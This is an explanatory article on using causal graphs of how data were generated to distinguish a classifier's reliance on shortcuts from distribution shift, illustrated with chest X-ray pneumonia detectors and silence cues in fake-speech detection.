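# Telling shortcut use from distribution shift when a classifier's performance drops, using causal graphs of how the data were made

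## Why the same drop in accuracy can have different causes

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a recording "real speech" or "fake speech". Developers rarely write the classification rule themselves. Instead, a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its answers mostly match the labels (the correct categories) attached to the inputs in a training set. Developers then estimate how well the classifier will do on new cases by measuring its accuracy on a test set, which is labelled data kept out of training. This estimate is reliable only if the data in deployment (actual use) follow the same probability distribution as the training data. Often they don't, and a classifier that scored 90% in testing might score 70% at a new hospital or on a new telephone network.

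Such a drop has two common explanations. Conditions may have changed so that legitimate evidence is harder to read, as when a different scanner adds noise to the picture. Or the classifier may have relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training set through an association that need not hold elsewhere. (Formal definitions exist and differ in detail; this one is enough to start with.)

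*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known case. The detector was trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, with pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% from the other. Its AUC, a ranking score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.931 on new images from those hospitals to 0.815 at a third. A separate network trained to identify the hospital did so almost perfectly, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. This suggests how the pneumonia detector could have gained from recognising the hospital, but it does not show that the detector used the token.

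An ordinary test set can't reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut, because it shares the accidental patterns of the training set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to use position. Rules based on shape, position or even the number of white pixels would each have solved the original task, so no test on pictures from the original distribution could have shown which one the network had learned.

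### The standard shifts, and what they leave out

A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the deployment data in the probabilities that produced them. Write X for the input and Y for the label. Textbook accounts sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes, and Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give medical examples of each kind:

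- Covariate shift: the inputs P(X) change and the relation P(Y | X) stays. A model trained on younger patients meets older ones.
- Label shift: the label frequencies P(Y) change and P(X | Y) stays. A disease is rarer at the new hospital but looks the same in those who have it.
- Concept shift: the relation P(Y | X) itself changes. New treatment protocols alter which patients with given features do well.

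In a fourth, less familiar kind of shift, P(Y) stays the same but P(X | Y) changes, for instance because new imaging equipment makes the same disease look different.

These categories overlap because P(X, Y) can be factored as either P(Y | X)P(X) or P(X | Y)P(Y). For example, a test might give the right answer for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, someone who tests positive has a 90% chance of having the disease. If one in ten is sick, true positives and false positives each make up 9% of all patients, so the chance is 50%. The change in label frequencies, P(Y), is enough to change P(Y | X), even though the disease and the test, and therefore P(X | Y), stay the same.

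The cause of a change in P(Y | X) cannot be identified from the change alone. Butler and colleagues list three possible causes: the process that links input and label may have changed, a hidden factor behind both may have become more or less common, or the data may over-represent certain cases. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. The input distributions differ, so the investigators reweight the training data to match, but this hardly helps. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, and calibrating the measurements fixes the problem. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, raise the same problem for data streams, where the usual definition counts any change in P(X, Y) as "drift" and so does not distinguish between changes that call for different responses.

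### Causal graphs

What the statistical categories lack is a description of the data-generating process: the thing measured, the equipment, the processing, the labelling, and the choice of which cases to include. A causal graph is a drawing of that process. Each variable is a node, each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. If the graph includes the relevant common causes, the joint distribution breaks into one factor per variable:

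P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ)

Each factor is a mechanism, and a distribution shift is a change in one or more mechanisms while the others stay the same.

A graph also implies which variables carry information about which others. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a given value. The notation A ⊥ B | C, read "A is independent of B given C", means that once C is known, A gives no further information about B. Three small graphs cover every way that consecutive variables can be connected along a path.

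In a chain, A → B → C, A influences C through B. For example, pneumonia causes a cloudy patch on the X-ray, and the patch causes a remark in the radiologist's report, so pneumonia and the remark are correlated. If the radiologist sees only the X-ray, conditioning on the middle variable, the patch, blocks the path. Among X-rays with the same patch, knowing who has pneumonia then does not help to predict the remark.

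In a common cause, A ← B → C, one variable causes two others. If each hospital has its own style of metal token and its own mix of patients, the token can predict pneumonia in the pooled images even though neither causes the other. Within a single hospital, the token no longer predicts pneumonia. This is confounding, and here too, conditioning on the middle variable, the hospital, removes the association.

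When two unrelated causes share an effect, A → B ← C, conditioning on the effect creates an association between them. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* illustrates this with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which either rain or a sprinkler wets the grass, and the sprinkler comes on at random, whatever the weather. If each has a probability of one half, then over all days, knowing whether the sprinkler was on doesn't help predict rain. Among days with wet grass, it rained on two thirds. On those days, if the sprinkler was off, it certainly rained, and if it was on, the chance of rain is one half. The way records are selected for a dataset, called selection, can create such an association without anybody deciding to condition on anything. If an archive keeps only patients who have pneumonia or a broken rib, then every archived patient with intact ribs has pneumonia.

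Longer graphs need nothing new. The general rule is d-separation ("d" for directional), which *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), from Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, sets out for beginners and Hitchcock (2010), in *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation*, states compactly. Trace every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set of known variables Z blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

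1. The path contains a variable in Z at which two arrowheads do not meet (the middle of a chain or a common cause).
2. The path contains a variable at which two arrowheads do meet, and neither that variable nor any of its effects further down is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between the two variables, the graph implies that they are independent given Z. The clause about effects further down matters in practice because conditioning on a photograph of the wet lawn introduces the same association as conditioning on the lawn itself.

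The rule has two limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes that a chain and a common cause imply the same independences, so we can't tell them apart from the data alone without knowing how the data were produced. Also, two variables connected by an open path may still show no association, because the effects along two paths can cancel out.

Causal inference also distinguishes observing a variable from intervening on it. Observing a variable means learning the value its usual causes produced. Intervening means setting the value from outside and leaving the rest of the system alone, which in the graph means erasing the arrows that point into the variable. In the pooled images, a token in the style of the hospital with more pneumonia is evidence of pneumonia, but moving that token onto another patient's chest does not make the patient sicker. In Pearl's notation,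 P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when X is observed to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when X is set to x. Barboza and colleagues distinguish this hard intervention from a soft one, which keeps the arrows but replaces the mechanism behind a variable with another, and they treat most kinds of drift as soft interventions. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner makes a soft intervention by changing how its images are produced.

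### Two detectors with the same score

This example is invented so that the causes are known. A detector has to tell fake speech from real speech. Half of the recordings are fake, and each recording contains two cues.

One cue a detector can use is the trace that speech synthesis leaves in the voice. This trace is the intrinsic signal, the part of the input that the label itself causes, and we assume it is present in every dataset of interest. A detector reads it correctly 90% of the time on a clean telephone line and 70% of the time on a noisy one. This kind of line noise is a channel effect, which means it changes the input but does not depend on the label.

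The other cue is the length of the silence before the first word. In the training corpus, classifying speech after a long silence as real and speech after a short silence as fake gives the correct label 90% of the time. This pattern is an artefact of the pipeline that produced the corpus, and in a new corpus the same rule is correct only 70% of the time. Given the label, the two cues err independently, and line noise does not affect the measured length of the silence.

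Detector A goes by the silence alone. Detector B goes by the voice trace alone. The training recordings come over a clean line.

| What has changed since training | Detector A (silence) | Detector B (voice trace) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| Silence agrees with the label less often | 70% | 90% |
| The line is noisy | 90% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

Both detectors score 90% on the original test set. A falls to 70% in the second row because its shortcut has weakened, and B falls to 70% in the third even though it uses exactly the evidence it should. Someone who sees only the two scores for a detector cannot tell which has happened.

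The textbook categories of shift do not distinguish the two cases either. In both rows the label frequencies stay at one half and P(X | Y) changes, so both shifts get the same name. The rate at which the two cues agree also falls by the same amount, from 82% of recordings to 66%. Because the numbers are symmetrical, telling the cases apart requires knowing where each cue comes from.

The silence cue also occurs in real data. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found that real recordings in ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark for fake-speech detection, begin and end with longer silences than many of the fakes, probably because speech synthesisers usually produce none. A small network given only the length of the leading silence reached up to 85% accuracy. They also trained a stronger model on whole recordings and then trimmed the silence from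 the test audio only. This raised the model's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common) from 7.35% to 35.32%.

In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) repeated the trimming with classifiers built on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech model. Error rose at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points. The evidence for heavy reliance on silence is strong, though slightly less clear-cut than in the toy version. As Müller and colleagues note, recorded silence contains faint background noise that a synthesiser may fail to imitate, so trimming can remove some legitimate evidence along with the accidental cue.

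The association has also weakened across the benchmark's successive editions. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) found that features of the non-speech parts separate real from fake less well in the 2021 test data and hardly at all in the ASVspoof 5 test data, whose designers deliberately trimmed non-speech intervals.

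### Two questions instead of one

Distribution shift is a difference between two datasets, and it exists whether or not anyone has trained a classifier. Shortcut use is a property of a model, which may or may not rely on a misleading correlation in its training data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction between the misleading correlation, which belongs to the data, and a shortcut, which appears when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. For example, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired each of five target sounds with a misleading background sound during training. When the background was missing from the test recordings, performance fell significantly for four of the five, including birds trained with wind and applause trained with laughter. It did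 not fall significantly for dogs trained with a ticking clock, so that model showed no sign of having used the misleading background.

A model's use of a shortcut can go unnoticed as long as the shortcut remains associated with the label in the same way. ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits coloured so that colour predicts the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that baseline methods keep high accuracy on this dataset when colour and label are related as in training, but do poorly when the relation is reversed.

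The causes are harder to separate in real data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained COVID-19 detectors on chest X-rays and found that the detectors lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from shortcuts, because patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both collections. A test at a new hospital exposes only the shortcuts that stop working there, so a model can keep its score and still rely on shortcuts. Detector B's drop, likewise, does not prove that it used one.

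Detector A's accuracy falls to 70% because of both a shift and a shortcut: the link between silence and label changed, and A was relying on silence. It is therefore more useful to ask which mechanism changed, and through which feature the change reached the model, than to ask whether the cause was a shortcut or a shift. For detector B, the telephone line changed, and the change reached the model through the voice trace. In a real deployment, several mechanisms may have changed at once, each causing part of the drop.

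The two questions also need different evidence, as the COVID-19 study shows. One explanation that did not involve shortcuts was that "positive" meant different things in the two collections. Many training images came from scientific publications and probably showed visible disease, whereas the outside hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the outside images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap persisted, which is evidence against this explanation but does not identify the features the detectors relied on. To identify those, the researchers had to alter the images, for example by swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and observing how the predictions changed.

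## Drawing a causal graph of how the data were made

DeGrave and colleagues could test a rival explanation for their detectors' failure because they knew how each collection got its labels. Drawing a causal graph means collecting that kind of knowledge and writing it down as arrows. The data supply little of it, since different graphs can imply the same independences. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) recommends a procedure for medical images, and most of it carries over to other classifiers.

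### From the history of a case to a graph

The first step is to list everything that helped to produce a case: the thing measured, the equipment, the processing, the people who labelled it and what they based the label on, and the rule for including it. Things that nobody recorded, such as a labelling policy or a manufacturer's image-processing software, still belong in the graph. Good records make the causes easier to identify. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) divides PadChest, a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays, by scanner maker and by whether the patient had a chest drain. Zech and colleagues, by contrast, had to look through images by hand before they noticed that two departments of one hospital used scanners from different makers, and that one department's images were stored in the archive with light and dark reversed.

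The next step is to decide whether the label causes the input (anti-causal prediction) or the input causes the label (causal prediction). Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that someone had edited the image before anyone labelled it. If the edit could have changed the label, the image causes the label. A radiologist who outlines a brain tumour would draw a different outline on an edited scan, so predicting the outline is causal. A laboratory result would stay the same however the image was edited. The same photograph of a skin lesion can therefore belong to either kind of task, depending on whether its label is a dermatologist's judgement that the lesion looks suspicious or a biopsy result. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to categorise, because the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the image.

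The third step is to sort the input's features into intrinsic signal, pipeline artefacts and channel effects, as Rubio and colleagues do for fake speech. In Butler and colleagues' melanoma example, photographs show both the skin changes caused by the disease and the ink marks clinicians draw around areas that worry them. The marks carry some information about the disease, since clinicians draw them in reaction to the skin. They still count as an artefact, because some doctors and institutions mark far more readily than others.

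The next step is to add an environment node for the source of each batch of data and decide which variables it points to. An arrow from the environment to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between sources. Leaving out the arrow makes the stronger claim that the mechanism is the same in every source. In one of Butler and colleagues' examples, a health service widens its screening for lung cancer and so finds more cancers early, before patients have lost much weight. In the graph for this example, the screening policy points only to weight loss.

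Selection needs its own node, with arrows pointing to it from whatever determines whether a case gets into the dataset. Castro and colleagues note that rejecting blurred scans has much the same effect as changing the scanner, and that selecting patients by diagnosis has the same effect as changing how common the disease is. Developers who rebalance the classes during training also change how common the disease is in their data, sometimes without realising it. Selection can also result from where the data were collected. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that MIMIC-CXR, a widely used set of chest X-rays, over-represents critically ill patients in intensive care.

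### Four relations between an attribute and the label

The last step is to mark how each suspect attribute came to be associated with the label. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, do this with one general graph, which they call canonical. In this graph, causal features X_c, which nobody observes directly, determine the label Y and affect the input X. Attributes A, such as the colour of an image or the hospital it came from, also affect the input but do not cause the label. The environment E is a special attribute that records where a case was collected. For anti-causal prediction, only the arrow between X_c and Y is reversed.

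An attribute can stand in four relations to the label:

- Independent: the attribute varies without regard to the label. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and Kaur and colleagues treat the hospital as independent of whether a slide contains a tumour.
- Causal: the label influences the attribute. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, some labelled as contradictions. Negation words are more common in the contradictions because writers use them to contradict.
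- Confounded: the attribute and the label share a cause. FMoW is a set of satellite images labelled by land use. Some regions have too many images of certain kinds because those images were easier to collect there.
- Selected: inclusion in the dataset depends on both the attribute and the label.

Kaur and colleagues give no real dataset for the selected relation, but Castro and colleagues' melanoma example can illustrate it. Doctors send a lesion for biopsy only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels contains only suspicious lesions. Suppose that harmless irritation can also make a lesion look suspicious. A benign lesion without irritation then seldom gets into the dataset. Among the lesions in the dataset, irritation is therefore evidence against cancer, even if the two are unrelated in the general population.

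Deciding how an attribute is related to the label takes judgement. Kaur and colleagues argue that region in FMoW is not a case of selection because nobody chose the images by their labels, but someone who knew more about how the images were gathered could disagree. The same attribute can also have different relations to the label in different datasets. For example, the hospital is independent of the label in Camelyon17 but strongly associated with it in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. The choice of relation matters because each one implies different independences for a shortcut-free classifier.

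### When the data can reveal the relation

An independent attribute is easy to recognise with a statistical test of whether A ⊥ Y. Kaur and colleagues also give rules for telling the other three relations apart, provided that the dataset records every attribute and that all the attributes associated with the label have the same relation to it.

1. If Y ⊥ E | A, the relation is selected.
2. If not, and X ⊥ E | A, Y, the relation is causal.
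3. Otherwise, it is confounded.

The first test checks whether cases with the same attribute value have the same label frequencies across environments. The second checks whether cases with the same attribute value and label have similar inputs across environments.

ColoredMNIST, the set of coloured digits, illustrates the rules. In Kaur and colleagues' version, colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images from one training environment and 80% of those from the other. Images of the same colour therefore have different label frequencies in the two environments, so the first test fails. Images with the same colour and the same label contain similar digits in both environments, so the second test succeeds. The rules therefore give the answer "causal", which is correct because whoever built the dataset chose each colour according to the label.

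The second test also fails if A and Y have a hidden common cause C. The path from the environment E to the input X is then E → A ← C → Y ← X_c → X. Arrowheads meet at both A and Y, so conditioning on both variables opens the path.

The rules stop working when the environment is correlated with the causal features, for instance because one hospital's patients differ from another's. The correlation opens a second path from the environment to the label and the input, through X_c, and conditioning on A and Y does not block it. Both tests then fail, and the rules return "confounded" whatever the true relation is. Kaur and colleagues conclude that a person then has to supply the relation.

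The first rule also assumes that the selection criterion is the same in every environment. In Kaur and colleagues' simulated example of selection, the criterion varies between environments, so the label frequencies vary even among cases with the same attribute value, and the rule would miss the selection.

### Five medical shifts

In medical imaging, the environment can affect the data at several points between the patient and the label, and Castro and colleagues name a shift for each. Their graphs include the image X, the label Y, and the patient's real anatomy Z, which nobody observes directly. The order is Z → X → Y in causal prediction and Y → Z → X in anti-causal prediction.

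| Shift | Type of prediction | Mechanism that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Causal | P(Z) | The new patients are older |
| Annotation | Causal | P(Y given X) | Trainees label the images instead of senior radiologists |
| Prevalence | Anti-causal | P(Y) | The disease is rarer |
| Manifestation | Anti-causal | P(Z given Y) | The same disease changes the anatomy differently |
| Acquisition | Either | P(X given Z) | The hospital uses a different scanner |

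Without Z, population shift and acquisition shift would look the same in causal prediction. Both change P(X) and leave P(Y | X) alone, so both count as covariate shift. But population shift changes the patients, whereas acquisition shift changes the images the same patients would produce. Castro and colleagues imagine a model that learned to outline brain tumours from research scans, taken mostly of older patients with a 3-tesla magnet, and is then used in ordinary clinics with 1.5-tesla magnets and younger patients. Giving more weight to the younger patients in the training set would help with the difference in age but not the difference in magnets, because the training set contains no images from weaker magnets. The investigators in Butler and colleagues' sepsis example made this kind of mistake.

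In anti-causal prediction, including Z in the graph lets us distinguish manifestation shift from acquisition shift. Both change P(X | Y) while P(Y) stays the same, but only acquisition shift comes from the equipment.

### Three disparities between groups

The same mechanisms can differ between groups of patients within one dataset. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, divide the image into features that the disease causes and features that reveal the patient's group, such as sex, age or location. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features give no further information about the label once the disease features are known. An arrow from the group can break this condition in three places, and Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give a medical case for each:

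- Presentation disparity: the group affects how the disease looks. Because referral policies vary, patients in different places have their ultrasound scans at different stages of the disease.
- Prevalence disparity: the group affects how common the disease is in the data. Unequal access to healthcare makes a patient's race predict the disease.
- Annotation disparity: the group affects the labelling. A language model extracts labels from radiology reports and does so less accurately in some languages than in others.

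The second case involves selection, because people without access to a clinic never enter the dataset. The first category is broader than any single shift in Castro and colleagues' table because it also covers groups whose hospitals use different scanners, so it combines manifestation shift with acquisition shift.

Jones and colleagues pair each case with a counterpart that has the same kind of graph but a legitimate difference. In these counterparts, breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and doctors properly consider age when deciding whether a patient's bone loss is osteoporosis. No statistical test can distinguish the two cases in a pair. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the difference is likely to persist in deployment, which requires medical and sometimes ethical knowledge.

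### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York, which had many pneumonia cases, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, which had few. The study describes the data in enough detail to draw a causal graph.

Of the Mount Sinai images with a recorded scanner type, 80% came from portable scanners, which staff take to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. NIH does not report its mix of patients, but Zech and colleagues believe it includes many outpatients. Radiologists wrote reports, and a different program turned each hospital's reports into labels.

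The classifier predicts partly from effect to cause and partly from cause to effect. Pneumonia causes the appearance of the lungs, but the label comes from a report by someone who looked at them. Editing the lungs in the image could have changed the label, while editing the metal token in the corner would not. The graph therefore needs separate nodes for the pneumonia, which is unobserved, and the label, as well as separate nodes for the lungs and the rest of the image. The hospital is the environment.

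| Arrows | Grounds |
|---|---|
| hospital → general health | Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker |
| general health → pneumonia | Assumption: frail patients develop it more easily |
| pneumonia → lungs in the image → report → label | The intrinsic signal, and the way the label was made from it |
| general health → portable scanner ← pneumonia | Staff use it for patients who are too unstable to travel |
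| hospital → portable scanner | Equipment and rules differ |
| portable scanner → lungs in the image | Assumption: picture quality differs |
| portable scanner → text in the image | Some portable images carry text that identifies them |
| hospital → token | Each hospital has its own style |
| hospital → label | The two labelling programs differ |

In this graph, the token is linked to pneumonia only through the hospital, so it is a confounded attribute. That link is very strong in the pooled data, where Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

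The portable scanner is harder to deal with, because it remains associated with pneumonia inside each hospital. The association is partly confounding, since poor general health makes both pneumonia and a portable scan more likely. It is also partly causal, since pneumonia can make a patient too unstable to move. Kaur and colleagues' rules can't handle a mixture of confounding and causation, and they would fail here anyway, because the hospital is correlated with how many patients have pneumonia. Looking at one hospital at a time also doesn't remove every such association. Among Mount Sinai's portable images, 41.1% of those from inpatient wards had the pneumonia label, against 32.8% from the emergency department, and a network could tell the two departments apart without error.

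Scanner noise is a channel effect if it varies at random from one patient to the next. If it is typical of Mount Sinai's scanners, it correlates with the label in the pooled data, which makes it an artefact.

Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to the hospital's role in the graph. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the detector's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 at a third. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 at the third. We would expect this from the graph if detectors use signs of the hospital, because those signs help only when the hospital predicts pneumonia, and don't help at a hospital the detector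 has never seen. The experiment does not identify which signs the detectors used.

### Two graphs for the same data

Zech and colleagues offer two explanations for the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai. Its patients may have been sicker, or its labelling criteria may have been looser, since the labelling program there counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A simple invented example shows why the data may not be enough to tell such explanations apart. Two hospitals each have X-rays from 1,000 patients, and the only visible sign of pneumonia is a cloudy patch.

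| | X-rays with a patch | Of these, labelled pneumonia | X-rays without a patch | Of these, labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 500 | 450 | 500 | 50 |
| Hospital 2 | 180 | 90 | 820 | 10 |

One graph that fits these numbers is hospital → pneumonia → patch, where the labels come from a laboratory test that is always right. Pneumonia affects 50% of patients at Hospital 1 and 10% at Hospital 2. At both hospitals, the patch appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others.

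In the other graph, human readers decide the label by looking at the X-ray, and the hospital influences both which X-rays arrive and how the readers judge them. The arrows are hospital → patch → label and hospital → label. Readers at Hospital 1 diagnose pneumonia in 90% of X-rays with a patch and 10% of those without. At Hospital 2, the rates are 50% and about 1%. These rates produce the same table.

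The two graphs give different diagnoses, however, if a classifier trained at Hospital 1 does worse at Hospital 2. If the first graph is right, the cause is prevalence shift: pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, but the classifier predicts it too often at Hospital 2. If the second is right, the cause is annotation shift: the same X-ray would get different labels at the two hospitals, so some of the classifier's apparent errors are disagreements between readers. More data of the same kind would not show which graph is right, because the second graph does not restrict how often patches occur at each hospital or how readers there label them, and so can reproduce any table of this form.

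Knowing whether the labels came from a laboratory or from readers would settle whether the readers' standards could have affected them. If they came from readers, staff from both hospitals could label the same sample of X-rays, which would directly show any difference in standards. Admission records could show whether one hospital's patients were sicker. Both explanations may be partly right, and Zech and colleagues attribute Mount Sinai's high rate to the two together.

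The same problem arose in a dispute over chest X-ray models. An earlier study found that these models wrongly returned "no finding" more often for historically underserved groups, and concluded that they underdiagnose these patients. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in age and in the frequency of disease could produce a similar pattern. In CheXpert, one of the datasets involved, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had the "no finding" label, depending on their race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. Developers can correct for such differences by resampling the data or adjusting the model's thresholds. If doctors had missed disease in some groups, however, the labels would be wrong, and the main remedy would be to relabel the images. The test set would contain the same mistakes, because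 it is a random part of the same data.

Specialists can often justify an arrow that the data alone can't establish. In CheXpert, patients with fluid around the lungs are 63.1 years old on average, and the others are 58.7. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) acknowledges that this difference does not prove that age affects fluid, but draws an arrow from age to fluid based on clinical evidence. *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) describes another graph of chest X-ray findings, for which three lung specialists discussed every arrow until they agreed. One relation still pointed both ways, and users have to choose its direction according to their question. When nobody can settle an arrow, it is best to keep both versions of the graph and check whether they lead to different diagnoses of the performance drop.

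## Deciding which dependence counts as a shortcut

A causal graph shows how each feature came to be associated with the label, but deciding which of those features a classifier may legitimately use also requires a definition of a shortcut. Rubio and colleagues propose one for fake-speech detection that starts from a causal graph and aims to separate shortcut use from the effects of a changed channel.

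### A definition for fake speech

In their graph, M is the mechanism that generated the recording. It is either a human vocal tract or a particular system for synthesising or converting speech. M has three direct effects:

- M → S. The label S is "real" if M is a human vocal tract and "fake" otherwise.
- M → Z. Z stands for the intrinsic artefacts, the traces that synthesis leaves however somebody implements it. An example is the phase errors of a vocoder, the component that produces the final waveform.
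- M → C_d. C_d stands for the pipeline artefacts, such as unusual silences or a typical peak volume.

The channel C_i, such as a telephone codec, has no connection to M. Z, C_d and C_i all affect the waveform x. The model turns x into an internal representation Ẑ, which is a list of numbers, and computes its prediction Ŝ from that. An ideal detector satisfies

Ẑ ⊥ (C_d, C_i) | Z

Once we know a recording's intrinsic artefacts, the representation of an ideal detector gives no further information about the pipeline or the channel.

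A model has a *confounded shortcut dependency* on C_d if two conditions hold together:

1. C_d is associated with S in the training corpus.
2. Ẑ depends on C_d given Z.

Rubio and colleagues attribute the association in condition 1 to the small number of generating systems in a corpus. The training part of ASVspoof 2019 has six such systems. If all six leave out the opening silence, that silence marks a recording as real in that corpus, even though a seventh system could easily add it. The channel appears in neither condition because they treat a change in it as ordinary domain shift.

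Neither condition involves a fall in performance, which Rubio and colleagues call a symptom of the dependency and not its definition. The symptom appears when P(C_d | S) differs between the training data and the new data. A definition based on the drop would miss detector A while it scores 90%, even though it relies on the silence and satisfies both conditions. It would also wrongly include detector B when a noisy line lowers its score.

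### What the graph leaves undecided

M points to both Z and C_d, so both are associated with S through the same common cause, and swapping their names would leave the graph unchanged. A good detector's representation depends on Z given C_d, so after the swap that detector would satisfy both conditions and count as relying on a shortcut.

The distinction comes from the verbal description of Z as a trace that does not depend on the implementation. This assumes that Z is stable across generating systems, including ones nobody has built yet. To make the assumption explicit, we add an environment node E for the corpus, with an arrow from E to C_d and none from E to Z, so the corpus can change the silences but not the voice trace. The ASVspoof 2021 data provide good evidence for the arrow to C_d, because the leading silence was cut from real recordings, which changed C_d without changing the human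 vocal tract.

The missing arrow is harder to defend, because corpora also differ in M. The ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data include 13 systems absent from its training data, and the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data use a completely separate set. The graph therefore needs an arrow from E to M, which opens the path E → M → Z.

Suppose one synthesiser leaves a detectable voice trace in 95% of its recordings and another in 55%. If the training fakes come equally from both, 75% of them carry the trace. In a new corpus where all the fakes come from the second synthesiser, only 55% do. Each synthesiser behaves as before, so P(Z | M) is the same. But P(Z | S) has changed, because S records only that a machine produced the speech, not which machine. A detector that used only the voice trace would miss more fakes in the new corpus, even though it uses no shortcut.

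To rule this out, we have to assume that every system of interest leaves the trace about equally often. We can check this for a measurable feature by comparing systems. Rubio and colleagues did so for the leading silence and found that how well it separates fake from real varies greatly between systems, which is a good reason to count it as a pipeline artefact. Nobody can run the same check on Z, because Z stands for whatever the true traces are, and nobody has measured those.

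This also makes condition 2 hard to test, since the test requires comparing recordings with the same Z. Comparing recordings with the same label instead can be misleading. For example, the synthesiser with the strong trace might leave no opening silence while the one with the weak trace leaves some. A detector that uses only the trace would then rate fakes without the silence as more likely to be fake, so it would appear to use the silence.

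Detector B shows a further problem with condition 2. When the line is noisy, B reads the same voice trace less reliably, so its representation depends on the noise even when Z is fixed. B therefore fails the ideal condition, although it has no shortcut. Leaving the channel out of the definition of a shortcut prevents this false alarm, but doesn't help if the interference comes from the pipeline. If a corpus stores most of its fakes at low quality, and low quality blurs the trace, then a detector that reads only the trace satisfies both conditions for a shortcut.

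### Encoding a feature and using it

Condition 2 concerns the network's representation, but accuracy depends on its predictions, and a network can encode a feature that its final layer ignores. According to the related-work section of *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for finding shortcuts in medical images, researchers can often recover sensitive attributes from a network's representations. Finding a feature in the representation is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it as a shortcut.

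An experiment by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, shows how much the information a model encodes can differ from the information it uses. They classified film descriptions as thriller or romance after inserting tokens that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A fixed, pretrained language model turned each text into 768 numbers, and they trained only a linear layer on top. They trained this layer in two ways. Ordinary training minimised the average error on the pooled data, while invariant risk minimisation also penalised reliance on associations that differed between the environments.

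On test data where the tokens always pointed to the wrong label, ordinary training reached 14.7% accuracy and the alternative 72.8%. Both classifiers used the same representation. If we take it as Ẑ, condition 2 has the same result for both, although one depended on the tokens far more. Rubio and colleagues measure how their detectors' errors change when they alter the silence, but they treat a change in the representation as the definitive proof of condition 2. It would be better to state that condition for Ŝ, because a feature that never affects the prediction can't lower accuracy.

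A feature isn't a shortcut just because a classifier uses it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures, some of which had a translucent watermark. In one version of the data, the watermark was on half of the pictures of each animal, so it carried no information about the label. But it covers part of the picture, and a good classifier may use it to work out what the picture looks like underneath. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. The networks trained on this version had an AUC of 0.89 on new pictures, whether the watermark was equally common on both animals, more common on dogs, or absent.

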